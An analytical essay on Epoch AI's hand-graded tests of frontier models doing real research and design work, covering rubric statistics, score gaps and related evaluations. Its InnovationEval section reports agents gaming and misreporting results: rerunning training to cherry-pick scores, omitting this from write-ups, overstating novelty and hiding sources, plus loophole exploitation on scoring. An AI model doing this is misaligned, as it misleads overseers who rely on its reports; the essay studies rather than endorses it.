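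The set is small largely because this kind of testing is slow. Six models doing 11 tasks produce 66 pieces of work, and a person has to review each one. A computer could mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in the time it takes someone to check whether one research report supports its conclusions.

Other tests on real work have the same limitation. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* defines an open-world evaluation as a long, messy test on a real problem, with a small sample and open-ended grading. One example is Nicholas Carlini's project at Anthropic, in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In another, Claude had to run a small shop in Anthropic's office.

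Epoch's test falls between these projects and an ordinary benchmark. The tasks are real and people grade the results, but every model gets the same tasks and nobody steps in to help. In open-world evaluations people often step in, because an agent that could do a task may still fail over something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. A person can solve the puzzle and let the agent carry on.

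Epoch gave each model its own workspace and Google account, which probably removed the most obvious obstacles of this sort. An agent with an account can open a shared document or build a spreadsheet as an employee would. Separate accounts also limit the damage from mistakes. The agent that nearly published an unfinished post in Ho's trial was working in a real newsletter's publishing page.

### The context of a new hire, and one attempt

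Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, which seems a fair starting point. But a new hire can ask a colleague about an unclear instruction, and after a few months will know what Epoch wants without asking. The models couldn't ask anyone, yet Epoch held their work to the standard for an employee.

Epoch could easily supply much of the missing context by writing longer instructions, but missing context doesn't seem to be the main problem in the two failures that Hong and colleagues describe in most detail. In one, the model had many examples of what Epoch wanted. In the other, it misread its own experiment, and knowing more about Epoch would hardly have helped.

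The models also had only one attempt at each task, which isn't enough to show how reliable they are. A model that produces an acceptable report half the time might pass on one run and fail on the next. Averaging over 11 tasks reduces the effect of luck on a model's overall score, but not on its result for any particular task.

The lack of a feedback round probably matters more. Epoch's staff get comments on their drafts and revise them, as Ho did with his own articles. The employee standard is work that Epoch would accept, which its employees don't necessarily produce on the first try. So a model's score of 65% doesn't mean a person in the same position would have scored 100%. To find out how a person would score, Epoch would have to give new employees the same instructions, forbid them to ask questions and grade their first drafts.

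Still, there is a case for leaving feedback out. Giving feedback takes work, and Ho wrote about forty comments on one article that he still wouldn't publish. If Epoch had allowed comments, the scores would have partly measured the commenters' skill. A single attempt without help is a reasonable test of whether Epoch can hand over a task completely, though a poor test of how useful a model is to someone who works with it all day.

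### Rubrics and graders

Epoch AI sets the criteria itself. It has advertised for a researcher whose job would closely match the work behind the Automation Reports: finding challenging tasks from real work, writing the rubrics, evaluating notable new models, and updating the tasks and rubrics as AI improves. Someone who does the work is well placed to say what counts as good, but a researcher who also knows the current models' weaknesses might, without meaning to, write more criteria about those weaknesses than an editor or designer would.

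Some of the criteria reflect house style. This makes sense for testing whether AI can do Epoch's work, since an editor would have to redo a graphic that didn't fit with the others. Epoch's particular taste is less relevant to other employers, but most office jobs require the ability to learn a house style from examples. The rubric score doesn't distinguish between a model that can't learn a style and one that has learned the wrong lesson from Epoch's examples.

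Epoch graded the work by hand. An AI grader would have been much cheaper, but AI graders tend to have the same weaknesses as the models they grade. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example from another test of AI on digital work. GPT-5.5 faked a render, an image that was supposed to come from a 3D project. To catch the fake, a grader had to open the project and inspect its geometry, which a model that can't reliably use the software won't do. The Center also cites OpenAI's GDPval, where the automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

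Even a five-point difference can matter, because an automated grader can be nearly as good as a person on average and still miss the most important faults. Those faults often don't show in the finished document, since a report can be just as fluent when its conclusion is wrong.

Human graders have weaknesses too. In their summary of the test, Hong and colleagues don't identify the graders or state whether they knew which model had produced each piece. A grader who knows may forgive a small fault in work from a model they expect to do well. It is easy to hide the models' names but harder to hide that a model did the work, at least when the grader already knows what Epoch's own version looks like.

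Besides the employee standard, which requires full marks on the rubric, Epoch has a lower contractor standard, the quality it expects from people hired for a particular task. In an invented example, a contractor gathering facts about a data centre might only have to get the facts right and record the sources, while an employee might also have to notice that two sources contradict each other and decide which to believe. A model that met only the contractor standard could replace the contractor, but an employee would still have to finish the work. The contractor standard is important in the November results.

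### Two models tied at 65%

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, each averaging 65%. The other four models, including open-weight ones, scored lower. No model could reliably meet Epoch's standards, and Hong and Burnham concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch."

The tie doesn't mean much by itself. If the two models' scores typically differ by 20 points on a task, in either direction, the standard error of the average difference over 11 tasks would be about six points (20 divided by the square root of 11). A real gap of five points could then easily show up as a tie, or as a lead for the weaker model. Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI in late October, and a test this small couldn't have confirmed or refuted a lead like that.

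The difference between kinds of work was clearer than the ranking. The frontier models did best at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when a task required judgement, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results, and when they had to pick up a pattern from examples.

Epoch AI goes further in its one-line description of the October report, saying that frontier models can handle well-defined tasks "reliably". The models still never met the standard on a whole task, probably because most of the tasks also require judgment. A model building an interactive data tool, for example, has to write code that runs, but it also has to decide what a visitor will want to see first. If it makes a poor choice about the display, Epoch can't publish the tool, even if the code is perfect.

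METR (2025) had suspected a similar divide more than a year earlier. It had measured a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but AI tools slowed software developers down in its trial, where many of the tasks took about an hour. One hypothesis was that models are much better at work that a computer can check, while people often use them for other work. Epoch's October results fit this hypothesis but don't test it directly. The open-ended tasks may also have been harder for people.

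The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Their gap to the frontier is easier to measure in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high on Epoch's index as the best closed models had six or seven months before. If the lag in office work is similar, the open-weight models in October were about as good as closed models in March or April, not long after Ho found Claude Opus 4.5 weak at data analysis and graphs. Assuming the same lag for all kinds of work is bold, though, and some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

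### GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment

Models could come up with promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. It is fairly easy to propose, for example, a study of whether AI models get worse at long arithmetic problems. To run it, a researcher has to choose the models, the problems, the number of repetitions, and technical settings that seem too minor to mention in the proposal.

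One of those settings, the token budget, caused a problem for Astra in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study, in which it had to evaluate other AI models. Whoever runs a language model can set a token budget to limit how many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it may produce. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a model that uses up its budget while still reasoning gives no answer.

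Astra set the budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, but Hong and colleagues classed them as a flaw in the set-up.

Suppose that out of 100 runs, 22 hit the limit and 60 give the right answer. Counting the 22 as wrong gives an accuracy of 60%, while leaving them out gives 60 out of 78, or 77%. Leaving them out makes the models look too good, because harder problems probably need more reasoning and runs on them will tend to hit the limit more often. But counting them as wrong understates what the models can do, especially those that reason at length. The low budget could even put a terse model ahead of a more capable one that takes longer to answer.

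A researcher who noticed the blank answers would check whether those runs had hit the limit, raise it and run them again. A pilot is useful largely because it is an inexpensive way to find faults in the set-up before the full experiment. Astra's pilot produced evidence of the fault, but Astra did not treat the surprising result as a possible mistake of its own.

Astra presented the blank answers as evidence about capability, but they were useless for that. A 22% failure rate would have been worth reporting if the experiment had tested how well models work within a tight budget, perhaps to save money.

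The mistake also shows why research is hard to grade with a checklist. Astra ran the experiment, collected the results and drew a conclusion from them, so a grader could tick off several items before reaching the one that undermines the rest. Someone who read only the conclusion might not notice anything wrong, because "these models often fail to answer" is a plausible finding.

### Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered graph

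Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style but still made a cluttered graph. Hong and colleagues published the graph beside the simpler chart that an Epoch designer had made for the same task.

By then Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart, so it had the technical skill. But the person who asks for a basic chart has already decided most of what it should show. A designer has to make those decisions, and much of the work is deciding what to leave out. Each extra label or line in a crowded graph may be accurate and relevant, but it makes the others a little harder to read.

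Examples are of limited help with this because a finished graphic shows the fonts, colours and layout, but not the data that the designer decided to drop. A model can copy everything visible in twenty of Epoch's charts and still miss the habit of cutting that made them simple. A new employee would have the same problem, but could look at the drafts or hear from a colleague that half of the labels should go.

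Clutter is also hard to capture in a rubric. Criteria for what a graphic should contain, such as a title, units and a source, are easy to write, but a model that includes everything will meet all of them. Penalizing clutter takes a criterion like "the main point is clear at a glance", which depends on the grader's judgment.

The pair of charts is only an illustration, because Epoch chose which pair to publish and its own designer made the better one. Epoch could test whether the simpler chart communicates better by showing each version to readers for a few seconds and asking what they had learned. Epoch's own verdict is enough to answer the narrower question of whether it would publish Fable 5.1's graph.

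### Why 65% is still a failed task

At Epoch, a report that meets 65% of its criteria goes back to its author, even though 65% is usually enough to pass an exam. The difference is partly due to convention and partly due to arithmetic.

Suppose a rubric has $n$ criteria, and a model meets each of them with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its average score is then $p$, but its chance of meeting all of them is

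$$P(\text{full marks}) = p^n$$

If the model has an 82% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it meets 8.2 on average but meets all ten only about 14% of the time. The table gives the chance of full marks for rubrics of different lengths.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 37% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
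| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A model needs about 93% on each of ten criteria to get full marks half the time. Gains near the top of the scale raise the chance of full marks far more than equal gains lower down. Going from 65% to 82% on ten criteria raises it by about 12 percentage points, while going from 82% to 99%, also a 17-point gain, raises it by 77. An employer who only hands over tasks that need no correction would notice little change during the first improvement and a great deal during the second. Hong and colleagues expect something like this, predicting that AI will cross the threshold on one task after another.

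The formula also shows how little 11 tasks can establish. A model with a 14% chance of full marks on each would fail all 11 about one time in five. If the 11 were a random sample of Epoch's work, zero passes would be compatible with a true pass rate as high as 24% at the usual 95% confidence level. So the October round is good evidence that models can't do most of these tasks unaided, but it doesn't rule out that they can do quite a few.

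Real criteria aren't independent, however. If a model collects the wrong data, its chart, main finding and headline will probably all be wrong. For example, one bad setting for Astra's token budget spoiled both the results and their interpretation. When failures cluster, a model gets full marks more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, it meets either all of the criteria or none, so an average of 65% means full marks 65% of the time. Epoch's models were clearly far from this extreme, because their typical output was partly right.

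The criteria also differ in difficulty. A model that always meets six of ten criteria and has a one-in-eight chance of meeting each of the other four also averages 65%, but if those four are independent, it gets full marks only once in 4,096 attempts. If the criteria are independent, the chance of full marks for a given average is highest when they are all equally hard. Even if they aren't independent, that chance can't exceed the chance of meeting the hardest one. A model's average is therefore a weaker guide to whether it can take over a task than its score on the one or two criteria it meets least often.

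Hong and colleagues suspect that the October scores partly reflect success on easier items, so they warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automation, in either time or difficulty. The last few items might take longer than all the others, or a single better model might handle them all together.

An average score can depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks, as results from Slay the Spire, a strategy game that Epoch also uses as a test, show. According to Mantell and Stewart, Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. If the two levels had equal weight, Astra's average would be 58%. Adding more runs at the basic level would raise that average even if Astra played no better.

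The headline figure also averages scores across different tasks. A model could average 65% by scoring 65% on all 11 tasks, or by scoring 95% on five and 40% on six. In the first case Epoch couldn't expect to hand over any tasks soon, while in the second it might hand over five after the next release.

A manager who receives work of this quality also doesn't know which 65% is right. Someone has to check all ten criteria to find the three or four faults, and they would have to look through the individual runs to find a fault like Astra's.

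### The chart task that Epoch removed

Epoch removed the basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had got full marks on it, the model's average would have risen only from 65% to 68%, but the headline result would have changed from no tasks passed to one in twelve. The absence of any pass is therefore partly a result of how Epoch maintains the set. If Epoch removes each task that models learn to do, the leading models will always fail most of the remaining tasks, however much of Epoch's work they have taken over.

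There are sensible reasons to remove such a task. Hand grading takes time, and Epoch learns little about the difference between two strong models from a chart that nearly always passes. But this means that Epoch's choice of tasks depends on what frontier models can already do, much as an ordinary benchmark's does, even though its standard for each task is based on human work.

Removing tasks also makes it harder to compare scores over time. If Epoch replaces an easy task with a harder one, a better model may get the same average as its predecessor. The ECI deals with this by using models tested on both old and new benchmarks to link the two. For the Automation Reports, the simplest solution would be to rerun a few older models whenever the tasks or rubrics change.

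Epoch could also publish, next to the average score, a running count of the tasks it has removed because models can do them, starting with basic charts. Readers would still need to know how much staff time each task takes, since a basic chart is presumably a much smaller part of the work than a research report.

Epoch's rule is that a task is ready for automation at 100%, but it began partly automating basic charts when Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one most of the time. This is reasonable because a person can check a simple chart in moments and ask for another if it is wrong. Checking a research report or an experiment may take hours, so a model that is right most of the time would save much less work. How reliable a model must be before Epoch can hand over a task therefore depends on how quickly someone can spot a bad result.

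## November 2026: how the six models scored

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round, a score that tied for the lead in October. Hong puts this 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, which therefore averaged about 82%. The gap is much larger than on the ECI, Epoch's index, where the two models roughly tie.

Epoch would still have sent back every piece of Fable 5.2's work, since each had at least one fault. But Fable 5.2 missed only about 18% of the criteria, roughly half the 35% that Fable 5.1 missed in October.

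### Claude improved and OpenAI's score stayed the same

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 65% (Fable 5.1, ECI 166) | about 82% (Fable 5.2, ECI 174) |
| GPT Astra | 65% (GPT-6 Astra, ECI 169) | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra, ECI roughly tied with Fable 5.2) |
| Gap | none | 17 points |

The two rounds are only roughly comparable. In both, Epoch graded six models by hand against the employee standard. Hong published the November results eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which left little time to write and test a new set of tasks, so most of the October set probably carried over. But even a few replaced tasks or stricter criteria could move an average by several points. If the November round was five points harder, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra would be five points better than its predecessor even though both scored 65%.

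The gap between the two companies is safer to compare than their scores. Under the same assumption that the round was five points harder for everyone, Fable's true gain would be 22 points and Astra's five, still a difference of 17. A change in difficulty would distort the gap only if it affected the two models differently, for example if Epoch replaced a task that suited OpenAI's models with one that suited Anthropic's.

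OpenAI's flat score is surprising given how much its model's ECI rose. Fable's rubric score rose 17 points while its ECI rose about eight, or a little over two rubric points per ECI point. GPT-6.2 Astra was about five ECI points above GPT-6 Astra, so at the same rate it would have scored about 76%. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single pair of models.

There was a hint of this in October, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but only tied with it on Epoch's tasks. In both rounds, OpenAI's model did worse against Claude at Epoch's work than you would expect from the index.

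### A data centre analysis good enough for a contractor

The round had one success. Two Claude models reached the lower contractor standard at analysing a data centre.

Epoch's researchers estimate how much power a data centre uses and how much computing it holds, often from satellite images, permits and company announcements. In one analysis published by Epoch, Ben Cottier estimated that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The two sites use different chips, so comparing them requires a common unit of computing as well as an estimate for each site.

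This simplified example of such an estimate uses invented numbers. Suppose a permit allows a site to use 130 megawatts, and cooling and other overheads take 30. If each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs two kilowatts, the remaining 100 megawatts can run 50,000 chips. If each chip is half as fast as a standard chip, the site has the computing capacity of 25,000 standard chips.

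Most of this is looking things up and doing arithmetic, which suits current models. The harder part is knowing what the inputs mean. If the permit covers four buildings but satellite images show only two finished, the site may have half as many chips as the calculation gives. The arithmetic would still be correct, and a reader who saw only the final table would have no reason to doubt the estimate.

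The Claude models' analyses still fell short of the employee standard, so they lacked at least one thing Epoch would require of its own staff. In the invented example, the missing part might be a judgement of how wrong the estimate could be and whether the error was big enough to change the site's rank among the world's largest.

Two models reached the contractor standard, which makes a lucky run less likely, although models from the same company probably share much of their training and tend to succeed on the same things. It is less clear how far the result extends to other data centres, because a site with detailed public permits is much easier to analyse than one whose owner publishes almost nothing.

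### Why a tie on the index became a 17-point gap

The ECI's imprecision is far too small to explain the 17-point gap in rubric score. At the rate Fable improved between the rounds, a gap that size corresponds to about eight ECI points. Models that roughly tie on the ECI might differ by one or two points, which would account for perhaps four points of rubric score.

The mix of benchmarks in the index is a better candidate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* likens the index to an IQ test, because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. Two models can reach the same total with different strengths, and Epoch's tasks may draw on only some of those strengths. Only hard benchmarks still separate the strongest models, so a relatively small group of tests may decide the order at the top. A model that is especially good at those tests can match the score of one that is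 better at office work.

Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was stronger in mathematics than in software engineering. If GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar profile, its mathematical ability would raise its ECI but help little with designing charts or drafting reports.

However, GPT-6 Astra already had that profile in October, when it tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's tasks. It was then three points ahead on ECI, and a weakness at office work could have cancelled out that lead. At Fable's rate of improvement, three ECI points correspond to about six points of rubric score, so an uneven profile might explain about a third of the November gap. It could explain the whole gap only if the two companies' models had become much more different in a single release.

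Training towards the benchmarks could also have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's ECI without making the model better at work. Its 65% fits this explanation and the others equally well.

### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is worse at work in general

GPT-6.2 Astra finished 17 points behind in Epoch's test but came first in another test from the same month, which used a larger and more varied set of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and cybersecurity. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the benchmark with 14 specialist data companies.

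The two tests overlap very little. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the most capable models to have the largest impact, and left out others such as government and real estate. Its 11 fields don't include graphic design or writing for the public, which make up a good part of Epoch's work. One model could easily be better than another at reviewing contracts but worse at deciding what to put in a chart.

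Kan and colleagues also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was bad at software engineering. This could have hurt it at Epoch, where one of the five areas in October was building interactive data tools. But a 17-point gap in the average over 11 tasks is a total of 187 points. If all of it came from two software tasks, Fable 5.2 would have had to beat GPT-6.2 Astra by more than 93 points on each, which would require nearly perfect work from Fable 5.2 and nearly worthless work from GPT-6.2 Astra. If it came from four tasks, the difference would still be about 47 points on each.

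Agents may also write code for work other than the data tools, such as analysing a spreadsheet, drawing a graph or running a pilot experiment. These programs are usually short, though, and the leading models were already good at coding and data analysis in October. GPT-6.2 Astra probably lost some points because of weak software engineering, but this probably wasn't the main reason it fell behind.

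The data centre result is a further sign that the type of task matters. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard on this work and GPT-6.2 Astra didn't. The work depends more on finding and interpreting sources than on building software, so the result suggests that Claude's advantage at Epoch extends beyond code, although this is only one kind of task.

### How much of the gap could be luck

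With so few tasks, chance could account for a good part of the 17-point gap, depending on how consistently one model beats the other. Luck would be a poor explanation if Fable 5.2 were 17 points ahead on every task, but if it were 60 points ahead on some and 30 behind on others, a slightly different choice of tasks could have erased its lead.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the November round had 11 tasks, as in October, and that the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task. Fable 5.2 would then typically finish somewhere between eight points behind and 42 points ahead on a given task. The standard error of the average difference is

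$$\text{SE} = \frac{25}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

The observed gap is about 2.3 times this. Two equally good models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in twenty. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the assumed spread.

| Assumed spread between tasks | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 4.5 points | 7 to 27 points |
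| 25 points | 7.5 points | 0 to 34 points |
| 35 points | 10.6 points | −7 to 41 points |

If the spread is 25 points, the interval barely excludes a tie, and if it is 35 points, the interval includes one. All three intervals also include gaps much larger than 17 points.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra stand out because they lead the index, not because of how far apart they finished on Epoch's tasks, so chance is less of a concern when comparing them. If they had been picked for having the widest gap among the six models' 15 possible pairs, that gap would be weaker evidence, because some pair will usually be far apart by luck.

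It is less certain that the gap widened between October and November. If each round's gap has an independent standard error of 7.5 points, the change between rounds has a standard error of about 10.7. A change of 17 points or more would then happen by chance a little over one time in ten. A steady Claude lead of eight or nine points would fit both rounds reasonably well, with some bad luck for Anthropic in October and some good luck in November. But if Epoch used mostly the same tasks in both rounds, any that happened to favour one company's models would have done so both times, and luck would explain less of the change than this calculation suggests.

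The two models tied on the ECI, so one might have expected them to score about the same on Epoch's tasks, give or take eight points. If the 17-point gap measured in November has a standard error of 7.5 points, it deserves about as much weight as that expectation. The best estimate of the true gap would then be around nine points, and the chance that Fable 5.2 is the better model for Epoch's work would be about 95%. These figures depend on the assumed spread and on how much one trusts the ECI, but an estimate somewhat below 17 points seems reasonable on most assumptions.

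More tasks would give a firmer answer. With a spread of 25 points, Epoch would need about 40 tasks to bring the standard error down to four points. It would then have to grade 80 pieces of work for these two models alone, not many more than the 66 that six models produced in October. Writing the 29 extra tasks and their rubrics would probably take longer than the grading.

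## November 2026: where the models fell short in research

Hong reported that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. The findings of several other 2026 studies match Epoch's fairly well on the reuse of ideas and less well on the reliance on first attempts. These studies provide little evidence about the other two weaknesses.

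### Reusing existing ideas

Reuse isn't a fault in itself. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a paper on what large groups of agents can contribute to science, notes that much published work applies a known technique to a new problem. It cites an analysis of almost 18 million papers, in which the most cited ones combined conventional knowledge with an unusual pairing of earlier work. But a person planning a study at Epoch would look up what others had published to find a question that was still open. A plan that repeats an existing study may not be worth carrying out, even if every detail is sound.

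Agents that work on AI research show the same habit. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of agents' solutions to AI research and development tasks, taking the best of three for each model and task. Most of them combined established techniques. After a manual review, only three (1.2%) still counted as novel, and even those used familiar components and were novel in their insight about the particular task. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new approach that worked. The low figure is partly due to the tasks, though, because they reward a higher score and a well-known technique is often the safest way to get one.

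For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings. As the title indicates, the models rarely proposed a new direction or argued that something was wrong. Both abilities matter at Epoch, where a useful study may well start from a suspicion that a popular claim about AI is false.

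Researchers are about the best judges of whether an idea adds anything to their own paper, but their plans for the next project might make them hard on a rival suggestion. An idea that starts from one paper will probably stay close to it whoever has it, so the fairest comparison is with what a colleague would suggest after reading the same paper. The survey also first appeared in June, months before Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

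*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) had five people rate ideas from groups of AI agents and from human teams, and the agents scored higher. That doesn't really contradict Epoch, which had already found in its October round that models could suggest promising research directions. A judge can rate an idea as creative without finding out whether anyone could turn it into an experiment, or whether the experiment would work.

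### InnovationEval: looking for a new training method

A month earlier, Epoch had tested the whole research process, from having an idea to showing that it worked. In this test, InnovationEval, agents had to find a new way to train a language model that was as good as a method in a recent human paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results. Epoch ran this test too, so it doesn't independently confirm the November findings, but it relies much less on Epoch's taste because the main result is a measured score.

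The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). It improves on a common way of training models to write code or solve mathematics problems, in which the model makes an attempt and a program marks it right or wrong. A single mark gives little information about what went wrong, because if one line of a fifty-line program is faulty, the mark applies to all fifty. Running the code often produces an error message that would help to find the fault, but the usual method doesn't use it.

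SDPO shows the model its failed attempt together with the error message, which helps it better predict what each piece of the answer should have been. Training then moves the model's ordinary predictions, made without the message, towards these better ones. Because the model learns from its own predictions, the method needs neither a stronger model to learn from nor a separate model to grade its answers.

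Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to running one AI chip for 125 days. The agents started from a strong existing method and had to beat it. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer. They had to do all the research themselves, from thinking of ideas and writing the code to running the training, analysing the results and deciding what to try next.

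Epoch compared each agent's improvement with SDPO's:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

Sol was the only agent that improved on the baseline, and Fable 5's method didn't help. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, that would be a score of 53.5. But Sol's method also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%, or a score of 51.5 in the same example. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

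Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. For them, the test showed whether they could implement an existing idea rather than come up with a new one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and dropped it after several experiments gave negative results. Fable 5 couldn't match the paper's score even when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

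A shortage of ideas can't fully explain the models' shortcomings. A method like SDPO has many settings that affect whether it works, so an early failure may mean that the idea is bad or only that one setting is wrong. Human researchers face the same uncertainty, but one who had read a paper reporting a large gain would have good reason to suspect their own implementation first.

InnovationEval compares agents with a single paper, and any paper good enough to be chosen as a target sets a high bar. Most human researchers given the same task and computing budget would probably not have discovered SDPO either. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built a broader test on the same principle, *ResearchGym*. They took five papers that had won prominent places at leading AI conferences, kept the data and the existing methods, and removed the method each paper proposed, which gave 39 smaller tasks.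 Using several papers reduces the influence of any one, but newer models may still have read the answers to each of the five.

Owen and Bye also stress that models are improving fast, and that recent ones score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Fable 5 and Sol were already a generation or more behind by November.

### How the agents described their results

Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they couldn't find a method that worked, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the training examples, so the same method gets a slightly different score each time. An agent that reports its best run can therefore show an improvement where there is none.

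The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the variation follows the usual bell curve, the best of $n$ runs will on average exceed the method's true score by

$$\text{apparent gain} = m_n\,\sigma$$

where $m_n$ is about 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Take the invented scores above, with SDPO ten points ahead of the baseline, and suppose that $\sigma$ is one point. Ten runs of a useless method would then appear to achieve about 15% of SDPO's gain, as much as Sol's method really did.

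The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training). Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or just incoherent behaviour.

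The models also overstated how new their methods were in the write-ups. They explained the mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work they had drawn on in their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" while building its method but never named SDPO as its source. Almost nothing in the write-ups was directly untrue, so a manager would have to check the runs behind each result to find the problem.

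### Relying on the first attempt

Making a first draft of a chart or research plan is often the quickest way to find its flaws, and Epoch's employees expect to write a second. In October, the models had one attempt at each task, which meant one submission. Under such a rule, an agent could still make three versions of a chart in its workspace and submit the best.

The agents in InnovationEval used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but they repeated themselves instead of trying something different. Another Epoch test, in which models play a long board game over and over, gives a little more evidence. Epoch AI reported in August that the models had improved little, if at all, from one game to the next, although they weren't bad at it to begin with.

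*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives the best evidence against a general inability to improve on a first attempt. It measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from their outcomes, using eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The model plans an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then plans the next one. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

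Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. The multiplier measures how much less computing a model needs to reach the same score, so a model that needs half as much has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight problems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, though even the low end is slightly better than the best human attempts.

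This seems to conflict with Hong's observation that models settle for their first idea. But TasteVal keeps prompting the model for experiments until the budget runs out, while an agent doing a task for Epoch decides for itself when it has finished. The weakness Hong observed may therefore be partly poor judgement about when to stop, and an employer could reduce it by asking for several versions. TasteVal also leaves out some of the hardest parts of the job. The problem is fixed in advance, a score shows whether each experiment helped, and the coding agent handles the implementation, where models that already knew about SDPO got stuck.

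How fast this ability is growing depends on the measure. Frontier models' computing multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final score shows no such acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. One likely reason is that the experts' progress slows towards the end of a run. A model that scores slightly higher than an expert's near-final result has therefore saved a lot of computing, so a small gain in score becomes a large gain in the multiplier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published three days after Epoch's November results.

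### Missing the key finding

Anyone writing up a spreadsheet of results has to decide which number belongs in the headline. Suppose a survey of AI use at work produces twenty figures. Nineteen are close to last year's, and the twentieth shows that older workers have overtaken younger ones. A report that lists all twenty in order is accurate, but most readers will miss the only news in it. An Epoch employee would check that the surprising figure wasn't a mistake, then lead with it. GPT-6 Astra didn't make this kind of check in October, when it presented a fault in its pilot experiment as a finding.

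Explaining to other people why a result matters requires knowing what they already believe, which the data can't supply. This skill is also difficult to test from outside, because any scored benchmark shows the model which result counts. TasteVal measures a narrower skill, which is whether a model learns enough from an experiment to plan a better one.

InnovationEval comes a little closer to showing poor judgement. Fable 5.1 presented one change as the main novelty of its method, although that change contributed little to the score. Researchers usually guard against this error with an ablation, removing one component at a time and measuring again. If a method gains 10 points with all its components and 9.8 without the supposed main novelty, that component contributed little. A model can easily run an ablation when it has the computing time, but it first has to treat its own explanation as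 uncertain. A model might also misidentify the main novelty on purpose to make its work look new, so this is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems.

### Preferring their own work, and why self-review doesn't repair it

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is probably the most serious of the four weaknesses, because it makes the others harder to fix.

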